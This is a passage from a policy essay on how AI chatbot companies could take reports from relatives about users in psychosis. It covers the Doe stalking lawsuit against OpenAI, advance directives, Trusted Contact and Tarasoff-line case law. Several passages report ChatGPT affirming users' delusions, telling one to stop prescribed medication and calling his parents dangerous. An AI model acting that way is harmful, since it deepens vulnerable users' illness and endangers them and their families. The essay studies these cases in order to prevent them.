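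But the case also shows how an outside account can mislead a reviewer who has nothing else to go on. Doe's lawyers cited a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a sign of violent planning. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh suggests that the title probably referred to the man's theory that mothers with sleep apnoea deprive their unborn babies of oxygen. Volokh calls this guesswork, but the complaint lists a file whose title states almost exactly that theory.

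### The court order of April 2026

A criminal court had found the man incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. On 8 April 2026 it ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him there from jail. Doe sued the next day, and her lawyers at Edelson PC requested an emergency order in their *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026). They wanted OpenAI to keep him off its products, tell Doe if he tried to return, and hand over his complete chat logs. They also wanted it to notify the police and other potential victims if it had reason to think he posed a threat. OpenAI agreed to suspend his accounts and take some steps to stop him opening new ones.

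On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the accounts suspended until a hearing on 6 May about a longer injunction. He also gave the company until 17 April to provide the chat logs to Doe's lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The temporary order does not settle whether OpenAI was negligent.

OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. "The situation" may have meant the man's release, since the complaint quotes a reply OpenAI sent Doe five months earlier. A spokesperson said in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) that the company was reviewing the lawsuit and had improved how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress.

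In November, Doe wanted OpenAI to ban the man, which it could have done without telling her anything about his conversations. By April she wanted the conversations themselves, because she thought they might contain plans to hurt her. A company that listens but discloses nothing could have granted the first request but not the second, although an adequate response in November might have made the second unnecessary.

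The man took no part in the hearing that cut off his access. OpenAI raised his right to free speech, and Volokh agrees that the procedure was constitutionally doubtful, though he sees no such problem when a company closes an account on its own initiative. Even so, a company that restricts someone because of what his former partner wrote should let him appeal. In August OpenAI had offered this man an appeal and reversed its decision within a day, which suggests that how well a company reviews an appeal matters more than whether it offers one.

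### Families looking for someone to tell

Some relatives never get as far as Doe did. In March 2025 a mother in Utah complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She wanted the advice to stop, but had not contacted OpenAI because she could not find a number to call. Gizmodo's *'This Was Trauma by Simulation'* published the complaint, one of 93 about ChatGPT that the agency had received over about a year. Gizmodo could not verify it because the agency had removed the names.

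She was asking for almost exactly what this view offers. OpenAI does invite outsiders to report content that breaks its rules, but that works best for people who have the content. A mother who has seen her son stop taking his tablets may have no conversation to attach to a report.

Many such families have turned to each other. Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, founded the Human Line Project after a relative became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and spent three weeks in hospital against his will. Brisson first messaged about 25 people who had described similar experiences on Reddit. About ten replied, and six of them reported a death or a hospitalisation. By August 2026 the project's support group had about 200 members, NPR reported. Relatives have their own channel because some found it painful to talk to people who still half believed their delusions.

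The project has mostly provided companionship and advice. According to Harrison Dupré, it has also collected nearly 250 reports of harm and talked to lawmakers in the United States and Canada. Brisson wants it to do more advocacy. A Stanford research team has published more specific recommendations for policymakers. It wants chatbots to stop flattering users excessively, make clear that they are not sentient, and transfer people in crisis to appropriate help. These measures would change how chatbots talk to users, but the Utah mother would still need somewhere to send her complaint.

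### How an intake could work

A company could start by asking relatives, through a web form, for dated observations instead of a diagnosis. The sleepless man's mother might write that he last went to work on the third of the month, that his lights are on at four most mornings, and that he has never talked about surveillance before. The company could ask about past episodes, medication, weapons in the home and anything he has said about harming himself or others. It should also ask how she knows each thing, since what she saw herself deserves different weight from what his ex-wife told her.

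To find the account, the company would need the user's email address, phone number or a link to a conversation the user had shared. Everyone who filled in the form would get the same reply after the same delay, whether or not the search found anything. Asking a relative later about the user's messages would confirm that the account existed, so the company would have to ask for everything at the start or send everyone the same follow-up questions.

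Some information could still leak. The Utah mother's son used ChatGPT on her computer, so she might have noticed if the chatbot's memory of him was erased the day after she reported him. A company could reduce this risk by waiting for its own review before changing anything and by spacing out the changes. It probably can't eliminate the risk for people who share a device.

A relative's report should prompt a person to review the account but should not trigger any restriction by itself, partly because a vindictive former husband can file one as easily as a worried mother can. The reviewer would check whether the conversations fit the relative's description and whether the company had flagged the account before. In Doe's case, that check would have connected her notice with the August deactivation and the strange emails that followed.

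If the reviewer agreed that something was wrong, the company could watch the account more closely and make the chatbot's replies more careful. The chatbot might stop speculating with the sleepless man about how his brother could have hidden a microphone, and encourage him to sleep and see a doctor. It would have stopped supporting the 19-year-old's wish to skip doses. It could do either without mentioning a report.

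Switching off memory is a bigger step. It would stop new conversations from continuing the old story, which is presumably why the 19-year-old's clinic included it in his plan. But he had agreed to that plan, and a user whose chatbot loses its memory of him without warning may react very differently. James, who was trying to rescue ChatGPT from OpenAI, kept his project secret because he feared the company would shut the chatbot down. If its memory had vanished without explanation, that would have seemed to confirm his fear. A company that switches off memory should at least tell the user that it has done so and how to object.

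Gentler changes can also backfire. In a 2024 interview study that Kahlon and colleagues describe, people who used chatbots for emotional support complained that safety messages felt like rejection when they were at their lowest, and one began to censor what they typed. If the sleepless man did the same, the company would no longer be able to tell how he was doing, soon after his mother had alerted it.

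### What the company would then know

A cautious company lawyer might advise against opening such a form, because what the defendant knew or should have known matters in a negligence case. OpenAI is defending a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University partly by arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That would be harder to argue if a relative had sent in a form about him the week before. Doe's lawyers use her notice this way, citing it as the third of three warnings that OpenAI had received.

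The consequences could go beyond damages. In Ewing v. Goldstein, a California appeal court held that a threat reported by a patient's father could oblige a therapist to warn the intended victim. If courts extended that reasoning to chatbots, a company that had promised only to listen to relatives might have to warn someone about what they reported.

This objection is weakened by the fact that a company learns of dangers whether or not it has a form for reporting them. Doe used ordinary email addresses, and her message reached OpenAI. Without a proper intake process, such warnings end up with support staff who may have no training in psychosis and no access to the account's history. A court may not look favorably on a company that avoided learning about dangers its customers' families were trying to describe.

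The lawyer would have a better case against a form if the company lacked the staff to read the reports. OpenAI's review team reportedly already struggles with the conversations its software flags. If thousands of families wrote in and nobody read their reports for a month, the company would have a dated record of every warning it had missed, and the families might have spent that month waiting instead of ringing a doctor. A company should probably accept reports only when it can commit to reading them within a day or two.

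### Relatives who hear nothing back

Doe's lawyers wrote that after her notice OpenAI "took no action she could see", and that the man's account stayed active and unrestricted until they intervened in April. Even if OpenAI had quietly made ChatGPT's replies more careful, under the rule of silence Doe would have received the same single email, and she might reasonably have concluded that the company had ignored her. Other relatives in her position might give up, or damage what trust is left by seizing a phone or threatening to call the police.

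A company can give relatives useful information without discussing the user. Its reply could explain that it never tells anyone the outcome of a report, so hearing nothing more doesn't show whether the company acted. The reply could also describe the early signs of psychosis, explain how to ask for an urgent assessment locally, and state that the form is no substitute for an emergency call. The company could publish how many reports it receives, how quickly it reads them and how often they lead to a change. A relative still wouldn't know what had happened to their own report, but could judge whether writing had been worth the trouble.

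This would help somebody like Doe much less. She had recognised the signs of psychosis months earlier, and needed to know whether the man was planning to attack her. If he was, a company that won't answer such questions could act only by going to the police.

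## The view that only a contact chosen in advance should be told

Suppose that two years ago, when he was well, the sleepless man had told the company to contact an old friend if he ever seemed to be losing touch with reality. The company could now write to the friend without guessing whom he trusts. It would not tell his mother, however worried she was, because he had not named her, and it would not tell anyone if he had never chosen a contact.

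If the company asked the user tonight for permission to tell his chosen contact, he would probably refuse, and the company could not know whether the delusion was the reason. But he was able to make that decision two years earlier. Following his earlier decision respects his choice without relying on him to recognize the delusion tonight.

Consent also removes much of the legal difficulty, since the Stored Communications Act and the GDPR both make an exception for it. Psychiatric patients wrote such instructions long before chatbots existed, and researchers have tested whether the instructions work.

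### Instructions for a later episode

A psychiatric advance directive is a set of instructions that a person writes while well about their care during a later episode. According to *Psychiatric Advance Directives* (Roa Contreras, Miner and colleagues, 2025), it can cover medication, where care takes place, whom to contact and who makes decisions on the person's behalf. *The Content of Psychiatric Advance Directives*, a review of 42 articles, found that patients generally wrote clear and clinically relevant instructions, though clinicians sometimes worry that these will be vague or unworkable. Patients often gave reasons for their instructions, such as a bad experience with a drug.

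Some forms also let people exclude relatives. A New Zealand form, Southern Health's *Mental Health Advance Preferences Statement* (2021), has one space for the people the writer wants included in their care and another for the people they don't. It also warns that staff will not always be able to act on the writer's preferences.

Often the person still agrees with the instructions when the time comes, but the decision is harder if they now object. Some patients prepare for this with a "self-binding directive", which asks doctors to admit or treat them during an episode even if they refuse at the time. Whether the earlier instruction should prevail over the later refusal is known as the Ulysses problem. In Homer's story, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release when he hears the Sirens.

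### Jessica's directive

Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026), in *Ulysses looks back*, describe what they believe is the first case report of someone using a self-binding directive. "Jessica", a widowed mother in her fifties with bipolar disorder, wrote hers in London in 2021, shortly before starting a new job she feared losing to another manic episode. She listed her signs of mania as spending a lot of money, not sleeping, and inviting random people into her life. When the researchers asked what staff should do if she later contradicted the document, she said, "They need to follow the plan I wrote when I was well."

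When she relapsed, she supported the plan at first. As her mania grew, she rejected it and said she had been depressed when she wrote it. This was partly true, because her mood had dropped during the drafting and her team had paused it. But the plan included a note in her own words that her thinking had recovered, and a psychiatrist's assessment that she had capacity. Staff eventually detained her under the Mental Health Act. Almost a year later, when she was well again, she said they had been right to follow her original wishes. She kept the self-binding part, asked that police attend only if necessary, and replaced a crisis contact after a bereavement.

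Jessica had good reasons for preferring her earlier judgement. She knew from several episodes what mania did to her work and family, she had predicted that she would refuse help, and she would have to live with the results after the mania passed. However, Stephenson and colleagues chose her case partly because she was keen to publicise it, and some other patients value mania and consider it part of who they are. For them, a directive might let one version of a person overrule another with an equal claim to decide.

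Notifying a friend restricts a person much less than detention does, so it needs less justification. But it would also have weaker safeguards. In England, two doctors and an approved professional must agree before they can detain someone, whereas a chatbot company would have a reviewer reading a transcript. It therefore matters a good deal how precisely the user has said when to notify someone. "Tell my sister if I say that I've stopped my lithium" leaves the reviewer far less to decide than "tell my sister if I seem unwell".

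### What the trials found

In a survey by the Duke University researcher Jeffrey Swanson and his colleagues, roughly 75% of people said they would want a directive, but few had one, according to Crisis Now. *Facilitated psychiatric advance directives* (Swanson, Swartz and colleagues, 2006) reports a trial that randomly assigned 469 patients with severe mental illness either to a session with a trained facilitator or to written information. In the facilitated group, 61% completed a directive or authorised someone to decide for them, compared with 3% of the others.

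A French trial found a similar gap. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports on 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had all been hospitalized against their will within the past year. Half could get help from a peer worker, someone who has experienced mental illness and is trained and employed to support others. In that half, 54.6% completed a directive, compared with 7.1% of those who only received information.

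Over the next year, 27.0% of the peer-worker group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the control group. The share admitted to hospital at all was similar, at 35.7% and 39.9%. The programme seems to have reduced compulsory admissions more than admissions overall.

It is less clear that the directives themselves caused the difference in compulsory admissions. Only 29 people in the peer-worker group used their directive during a crisis, yet that group had 26 fewer people with compulsory admissions than the control group. Unless almost every use prevented a compulsory admission, some of the benefit probably had another source, such as talking to the peer worker. The clinicians also knew which group each patient was in, and this could have influenced their decisions to detain.

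Other trials have had mixed results. Tinland and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis of five trials, by Molyneaux and others, which found that advance statements cut the risk of compulsory admission by 25%. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites another meta-analysis that found a 23% reduction. But *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits* (Ruchlewska, Wierdsma and colleagues, 2014) notes that a larger trial failed to repeat the benefit found in an early one. *Advance decision-making in mental health* adds that systematic reviews of the same trials have reached different conclusions. A modest reduction in compulsory admissions seems likely when patients get real help with writing the document. The trials tested whole plans, mostly with clinicians involved, so they can't show what effect a message to a friend would have.

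Even a good directive is useless if nobody reads it. Jessica's records carried an alert that staff must read her directive, but of at least 13 professionals who dealt with her during the crisis, only two used it to plan her treatment. Both had worked in a team involved in the research project. A chatbot company has an advantage because it can store the instruction in the same account where the signs appear.

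### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI began rolling out its version on 7 May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the following steps, and the company's help pages add some details:

1. The user opens the settings, enters the name and email address of one adult, and ticks a consent box.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline or don't answer, the user can choose someone else.
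3. Software looks for conversations in which the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. If it finds one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
5. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short notice by email, text message or in the app.

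The notice contains no transcripts or details of the chat. The sample in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* tells the contact that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and asks the contact to reach out. It also warns that the system can misread a conversation, and tells contacts they aren't responsible for keeping the user safe. That seems a sensible amount to say, because a friend needs to know that a call tonight matters and can learn the rest from the user.

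The warning in step four lets the user speak to the contact first. A woman who learns that her brother may soon get a message can ring him and explain things in her own way. OpenAI promises not to send any conversation to human review under this feature unless the user has received the warning.

The published trigger for alerting the contact covers self-harm but not signs of mania, delusion or psychosis, which Futurism had asked about in March, before the launch. The launch post refers to self-harm, and by August the help page referred more narrowly to suicide. Even if the sleepless man had named his friend in May, the friend would not be alerted tonight, because the man has not talked about harming himself.

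Each account can have only one contact, whom the user can remove at any time. The feature works on personal accounts but not on the shared workspaces that employers and universities buy, so a doctoral student who develops a grand theory on a university account could not use it.

### The alerts for parents

Trusted Contact extends the parental controls that OpenAI introduced for teenagers in September 2025, a month after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that once a parent and a teenager link their accounts by invitation, the parent can change settings such as whether ChatGPT refers to saved memories and whether OpenAI may use the teenager's conversations to improve its models. The parent may also receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress.

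"Acute distress" is a broader trigger than suicide. A terrified 17-year-old who believes that classmates are poisoning her might meet it, while a 19-year-old with the same belief would not meet the adult trigger. Parents have legal responsibility for a 17-year-old, which is a reason to treat the two differently. But a first episode of psychosis often comes in the late teens or twenties, so many people lose the broader protection at about the age when they are most likely to need it.

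### A setting that few people see

In September 2026, Rhitu Chatterjee tested how easily ChatGPT users could learn about its Trusted Contact feature. She, her editor and several other users they asked had never received a message about it, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). A colleague, Megan Lim, then opened a new account. The app asked her to pick a voice but did not mention Trusted Contact. When she asked the chatbot about the feature, it said she might be thinking of another app. It did not confirm that the feature existed until Chatterjee insisted.

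OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact does not yet work with ChatGPT's voice mode, which may partly explain the confused answer. It also said that when someone types about suicidal thoughts and serious distress, ChatGPT "may" tell them to set up a contact. That is late, because the feature does nothing until the contact accepts. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, would prefer to offer the feature to everyone before any emergency.

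OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave NPR no figures. The trials of advance directives are a reason to doubt that many people will sign up by themselves. Among patients who received only written information, 3% completed a directive in one trial and 7.1% in the other, even though they all had a serious mental illness and a researcher had explained the idea to them. Users who have to find a setting for themselves get less help than those patients did, though the setting takes only a few minutes to complete.

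Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs the suicide-prevention charity Now Matters Now, held focus groups with people who had suicidal thoughts or had survived an attempt. Participants suggested an option to choose someone in advance, "while they were thinking clearly", they could reach out to under great stress. However, they already attended peer-support groups, so they were used to talking about suicide with others.

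Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, doubts that a chatbot can persuade people who have never told anyone. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. They may see a message to a sister as one more burden. Lockman also points out that a trained clinician would help a patient decide whom to name, which an app does not do.

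Sophie Rottenberg may have been such a person. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts how the 29-year-old discussed her suicidal thoughts with the chatbot for months and hid them from her parents, her best friend and her therapist. She died in February 2025, before Trusted Contact existed. She was close to several people who would surely have accepted an invitation, but nobody can know whether she would have sent one. Someone who confides in a chatbot because it isn't a person may lose that reason for confiding if the chatbot can lead to a contact being alerted.

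### What stockbrokers have to ask

American stockbrokers have used trusted contacts since February 2018. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees them, requires firms under Rule 4512 to make reasonable efforts to get the name of an adult trusted contact when an individual opens an account. Firms must also ask existing customers when updating their details. A customer can decline and still open the account.

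The firm must explain in writing when it may get in touch with the customer's trusted contact and may tell them about the account. It may do so to deal with possible financial exploitation, to check the customer's health or contact details, or to find out who holds a power of attorney. The trusted contact cannot trade or withdraw money.

FINRA's Rule 2165 lets a firm hold a withdrawal or a trade if it reasonably suspects that someone is exploiting a customer who is 65 or older, or an adult whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. The first hold can last up to 15 business days, and the firm can extend it if its review supports the suspicion. The firm must notify the trusted contact within two business days, unless it can't reach that person or suspects them of the exploitation.

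A chatbot company could copy several parts of the brokers' approach. Because brokers ask every customer to name a contact, a customer who names her son isn't admitting that anything is wrong with her. They also ask on an ordinary day, when she can think about it calmly. The exception for a contact under suspicion would be useful when a user describes her named contact as violent.

A broker's grounds for contacting someone apply less well to a chatbot company. A broker who sees an 80-year-old try to send her savings to a stranger has a specific transaction to examine, and delaying it for two weeks usually does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. A chatbot company that suspects a delusion has only its interpretation of what the user typed. It would help if the user had explained beforehand what her delusions look like.

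### A statement written for psychosis

*Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) proposes something close to this, called a digital advance statement. A patient, ideally with a clinician, would turn a relapse prevention plan into instructions for the chatbot. *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025) says these instructions might include themes from past delusions, early warning signs, and permission for the chatbot to step in gently if the pattern returns. The patient could also write herself a message for the chatbot to show when she seems unsure what is real.

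The proposal mainly concerns what the chatbot says to the patient, but the same document could name people to contact. An invented woman of 38, who has had two manic episodes with delusions, might write:

- My early signs are messaging after two in the morning on three nights out of four, saying that my tablets are dulling my mind, and finding messages in number plates.
- If you see two of these, show me the note I wrote in March and stop helping me with business plans until I have slept.
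- If they continue for another two days, tell my sister. If she doesn't reply within a day, tell my friend Daniel.
- Never tell my mother or my former husband, even if they write to you.
- Say that my early signs are back and that I would like a visit. Don't pass on anything I typed.
- If I try to remove my sister, wait five days.

With these instructions, the company would not have to decide whether a belief about number plates was a delusion, because she has already told it what the belief means for her. The company can also see the signs she listed. Another person would list different signs, since late nights mean little for a nurse on night shifts. The company could still misread a joke or a short story about number plates, which is one reason to require two signs and a delay before telling anyone.

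The statement would itself be very sensitive, because it might reveal a psychiatric history that she had never mentioned in a chat. She could leave out her diagnosis, since the company needs only the signs and the names, but an informed reader could guess it. Some people will reasonably prefer to give the list to a sister rather than to the company.

Morrin's team wants clinicians and people who use mental health services to design these statements together, and says in the preprint of *Delusions by design?* that trials are urgent. Experience with directives suggests that people should have help writing the statements. In the study that Jessica joined, drafting a directive took an average of 38 minutes with a facilitator, and finishing it took another 78 with a clinician. A company could offer a template much more cheaply, but far fewer people would probably complete it.

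### Removing the contact

OpenAI lets users remove a contact whenever they like, which makes sense for a feature that people may set up on a whim. But this also lets a user cancel the instruction at the moment it was meant for. If the woman becomes manic and believes that her sister is spying on her, she will probably remove the sister that evening. The warning in step four would make this more likely, because she would then know that a message may be coming.

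Even then, the sister would receive a brief notice that she had been removed, according to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*. If she knew the early signs, she might recognise the removal as one of them and ring. But she might equally think it was because of a quarrel, or because the woman had chosen someone else.

A waiting period would deal with this more directly. The woman would choose its length while well, and the company could still notify her sister until it ended. OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* says that a contact who asks the support team to remove them may have to wait up to a week. That delay is presumably administrative, but a company could deliberately build one for users who ask for it.

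The waiting period could endanger people who have urgent, sane reasons to remove a contact. A woman who has just left a violent husband can't wait five days, and he may have pressured her into naming him. The company could make an exception for anyone who says the contact is dangerous. But a person with a persecutory delusion may say the same thing and believe it, so the exception would often defeat the purpose of the waiting period.

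Naming two people might work better. The company would remove the sister immediately, and any notice during the next five days would go to Daniel. The company would not message someone the woman now fears, and she would keep some of the protection she asked for. If she removed both on the same night, the company would have to choose between her decision to name them and her decision to remove them. Without a clinician, it should probably follow the later one.

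European law may require that anyway. The GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time and requires withdrawing it to be as easy as giving it. A company that relied on the woman's consent to tell her sister about her health could hardly keep relying on it for five days after she had withdrawn it. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act has no such rule, so a waiting period she had agreed to would more likely be lawful there.

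### People with no reason to plan

All of these arrangements suit people who already know what an episode looks like. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. After taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, he slept about five hours in six nights and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. ChatGPT encouraged him, and he later recalled ignoring all advice from his family, friends and doctors. Before that week, he had no more reason than most people to write an advance statement about psychosis. Most of the Vanderbilt patients were also in their first episode.

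His partner and a friend noticed anyway and went with him to an emergency department. Once he had improved, he agreed to keep a restriction on chatbot use in his care plan. That would have been a good time to write a digital advance statement too, since he had just learned his early signs and who had helped. Clinics could offer one to every patient recovering from a first episode, to protect them against a second.

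To cover the first episode as well, a company would have to ask every user for a contact at sign-up, as brokers do, and list signs of psychosis among the reasons for getting in touch with that person. Far more people would have a contact on file. But a man who typed in his brother's email address at 22 to get past a registration screen has not really considered whether, at 34, his brother should hear that he may be delusional. The company could ask him again every year and explain each time what it would tell his brother and when.

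## The view that a relative may be told without the user's consent

Suppose the sleepless man, who never named a contact, tells the chatbot that he is going to climb along the outside of his building tonight to find the cable his brother uses. The chatbot has shown him a crisis line twice, and he has refused its offer to have someone ring his mother. On this view, the company may tell her anyway.

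### The night porter

A hotel porter finds a guest on the fire escape at three in the morning. The guest calmly says that the building is about to lift off, and asks him not to wake his wife. Most people would think the porter should wake her. He can see the danger for himself, a fall would probably kill the man, and knocking on a door takes almost no effort. The guest's objection counts for less than usual because he would presumably withdraw it if he understood that the building wasn't going to lift off.

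People who agree that the porter may tell the man's wife can still disagree about whether a chatbot company may contact a user's relative. The porter can see the man on the fire escape and knows who his wife is. The company's reviewer is reading a message that might be the opening of a short story, and the company may have to guess whether the user has a mother, how to reach her and whether he is safe with her. A mistaken notice about psychosis may also be remembered longer than a mistaken knock on the door. The argument for telling a relative therefore depends on the quality of the company's evidence, and it applies only to dangers grave enough to justify some mistakes.

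Relatives may be a gentler choice than the police. The man's mother could sit with him until morning, whereas he might see two officers at the door as proof of the plot. But the emergency exception in the US Stored Communications Act covers disclosures only to government bodies. If the Act applies to chatbots, an American company could not act on this view in full until Congress changed the Act.

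On this view, a company may tell a relative without the user's consent. Most of the case law concerns when someone must disclose, so a ruling that someone was not liable for staying silent doesn't mean they were forbidden to speak. The cases are still useful because judges have spent fifty years deciding when danger outweighs confidentiality, and some of the people who sued were parents.

### Tarasoff

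In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help get Poddar committed. They detained him, thought he seemed rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then ordered no further action, and nobody warned Tatiana or her parents. Poddar persuaded Tatiana's brother to share a flat with him near her home, and in October he killed her.

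In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that the parents could sue the therapists if these allegations were true. American law does not normally make one person responsible for controlling another, or for warning people about him. The court relied on an exception for anyone with a "special relationship" to the dangerous person or the victim, and decided that treating a patient created such a relationship. A therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the victim, telling others who are likely to warn the victim, or calling the police.

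The American Psychiatric Association had argued that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The judges replied that a warning harms a patient far less than locking him up, so it requires less certainty. They called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims". They also told therapists to disclose a confidence only when necessary, and then discreetly. Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because Moore and his colleagues had allegedly predicted the killing. He would not have held therapists liable for failing to predict one, because he doubted that the profession had any reliable standard for predicting violence.

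The parties later settled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctor-Patient Secrecy Has Its Limits*, so no jury decided whether Moore had done enough by going to the police. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, the law professor Anat Lior (2026) counts 29 states that now require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit it and four that do neither. The difference between requiring and permitting may matter, because Edwards linked only the mandatory laws to a rise in homicides.

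If the sleepless man told a therapist in California that he was taking a knife to his brother's flat, the therapist would probably have to protect the brother. The therapist might do that by ringing the mother, but would be telling her about the threat because she could reach the brother, not because her son was ill.

### Parents who wanted to be told

Two years later a California appeal court considered a suit by the parents of Tammy Bellah, an outpatient of the Berkeley psychiatrist Daniel Greenson. Greenson had recorded in his notes that she was disposed to suicide. She died of an overdose in April 1973, while her parents were spending the academic year in New Jersey. They sued him partly for not telling them how serious her condition was.

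In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the California Court of Appeal held that Greenson had no duty to tell Tammy's parents about her suicidal tendencies. The judges read *Tarasoff* as allowing a therapist to break a confidence to prevent violence against other people, and thought that a duty to reveal suicidal tendencies could inhibit treatment. Greenson did owe Tammy proper care, but her parents sued too late for the court to decide whether he had provided it. CAMFT, an association of Californian therapists, advises that no list of steps suits every suicidal client. A psychiatrist might therefore decide that proper care included ringing a parent, but the parent could not insist on it.

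One question in Thompson v. County of Alameda was whether the county should have warned a dangerous person's mother about him. The county had held James F., a juvenile offender, for 18 months. It allegedly knew he had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood if released, but had not said which one. It sent him to his mother's home on temporary leave without telling her about the threat. Within a day, he murdered a neighbour's son in his mother's garage.

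In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the Supreme Court of California held that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because James had not threatened an identifiable victim. The majority feared that officials would have to issue so many warnings that people would stop heeding them. They borrowed an illustration from a law review, in which one person in a thousand will kill and a test classifies people correctly 95% of the time. Testing 100,000 people would then correctly identify 95 future killers but wrongly flag 4,995 harmless people. The majority also doubted that James's mother, if warned, would have told the neighbours or watched him every minute.

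Justice Tobriner, who had written the Tarasoff opinion, dissented. He pointed out that the arithmetic came from an argument about locking people up, which nobody was proposing. The majority had mainly considered whether James's mother would pass the warning on, but Tobriner considered how she might have used it herself, by keeping track of where James went and making sure that he was never alone with small children.

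Tobriner's question is the more useful one for chatbots, because a mother who hears that her son plans to climb out of a window does not need to warn anyone else. But James was under 18 and his mother was his legal custodian, whereas the sleepless man is 34 and his mother can only try to persuade him or call for help.

### Pastors, school counsellors and a hotel

A chatbot company has no patients, so cases about people without clinical training may be a better guide. Kenneth Nally, aged 24, belonged to a large Protestant church in Los Angeles whose pastors offered religious counselling. In March 1979 he took an overdose. In hospital he told two of the pastors that he was sorry he had not succeeded, but they did not pass this on. About three weeks after the overdose he shot himself, and his parents sued the church.

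In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California held that counsellors who are not therapists have no duty to refer a suicidal person to one. Knowing about a danger, or being able to foresee it, did not create a duty without a special relationship. The judges also worried that people who most needed help would avoid counsellors if confiding in one could put them in a psychiatric ward.

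A chatbot company could argue that it is in much the same position as the pastors. It offers conversation without professional treatment and has no control over where the user goes next. However, the court also wanted to avoid discouraging voluntary and non-commercial help, and a company that charges a monthly subscription can't easily claim to provide that.

The case also shows that telling relatives may not be enough. Nally's doctors had told his parents that he was suicidal, but when a psychiatrist offered to come to the house and arrange an involuntary admission, they refused. His mother said, "no, that's a crazy hospital. He's not crazy." They had also asked a doctor to tell other people that he was in hospital only for pneumonia.

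Three years later Maryland's highest court reached a different result in a case about a child. Nicole Eisel, aged 13, told friends at school that she meant to kill herself. They told a counsellor, who told Nicole's own counsellor. Both counsellors questioned Nicole, who denied saying it, and neither told her parents. She died soon afterwards in an apparent murder-suicide pact with another 13-year-old, in a public park on a school holiday.

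In *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991), the Supreme Court of Maryland allowed a father's claim over the death of his daughter, Nicole, to proceed. It held that school counsellors with evidence that a pupil intends suicide must take reasonable care to prevent it, which may include warning a parent. Nicole's denial that she was suicidal did not settle the matter, since an adolescent may well tell a friend what she hides from an adult. According to the American School Counselor Association's *Student Suicide*, the judges treated foreseeability as the leading factor. But they also relied on the school's responsibility for its pupils, a state law on preventing youth suicide, and the father's legal power over his daughter, which would have allowed him to keep her at home.

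The Maryland judges also discussed a 1975 case in which a drunk hotel guest without luggage wandered the twenty-first floor in confusion before jumping. His family said the management knew that people chose the building for suicide, and a federal court in Georgia refused to rule out that the hotel had a duty to him. Courts have rarely considered such a duty for an ordinary business towards an adult customer, and the Maryland judges thought the Georgia decision arguably went too far.

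### A father's phone call

In June 2001 Geno Colello, a former Los Angeles police officer, was in despair because his former girlfriend was seeing someone else. His therapist, David Goldstein, got Colello's permission to speak to his father. That evening Colello told his father that he was thinking of harming the new boyfriend, and his father told Goldstein. Goldstein arranged for Colello to enter hospital voluntarily, but a psychiatrist there discharged him the next day, although Goldstein had urged the psychiatrist to keep him there over the weekend. The day after that, Colello killed the boyfriend, Keith Ewing, and himself.

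By then California had a statute protecting therapists from such lawsuits unless "the patient" had communicated a serious threat. Goldstein argued that he had heard of the threat only from the patient's father. In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), the California Court of Appeal held that a threat reported by a close relative to help with the patient's treatment could count as the patient's own communication. The court did not decide whether this report was serious enough to require a warning. In a law-review note, Gwynneth Smith criticised the court for widening the duty and argued that involuntary commitment law would better protect both confidentiality and victims.

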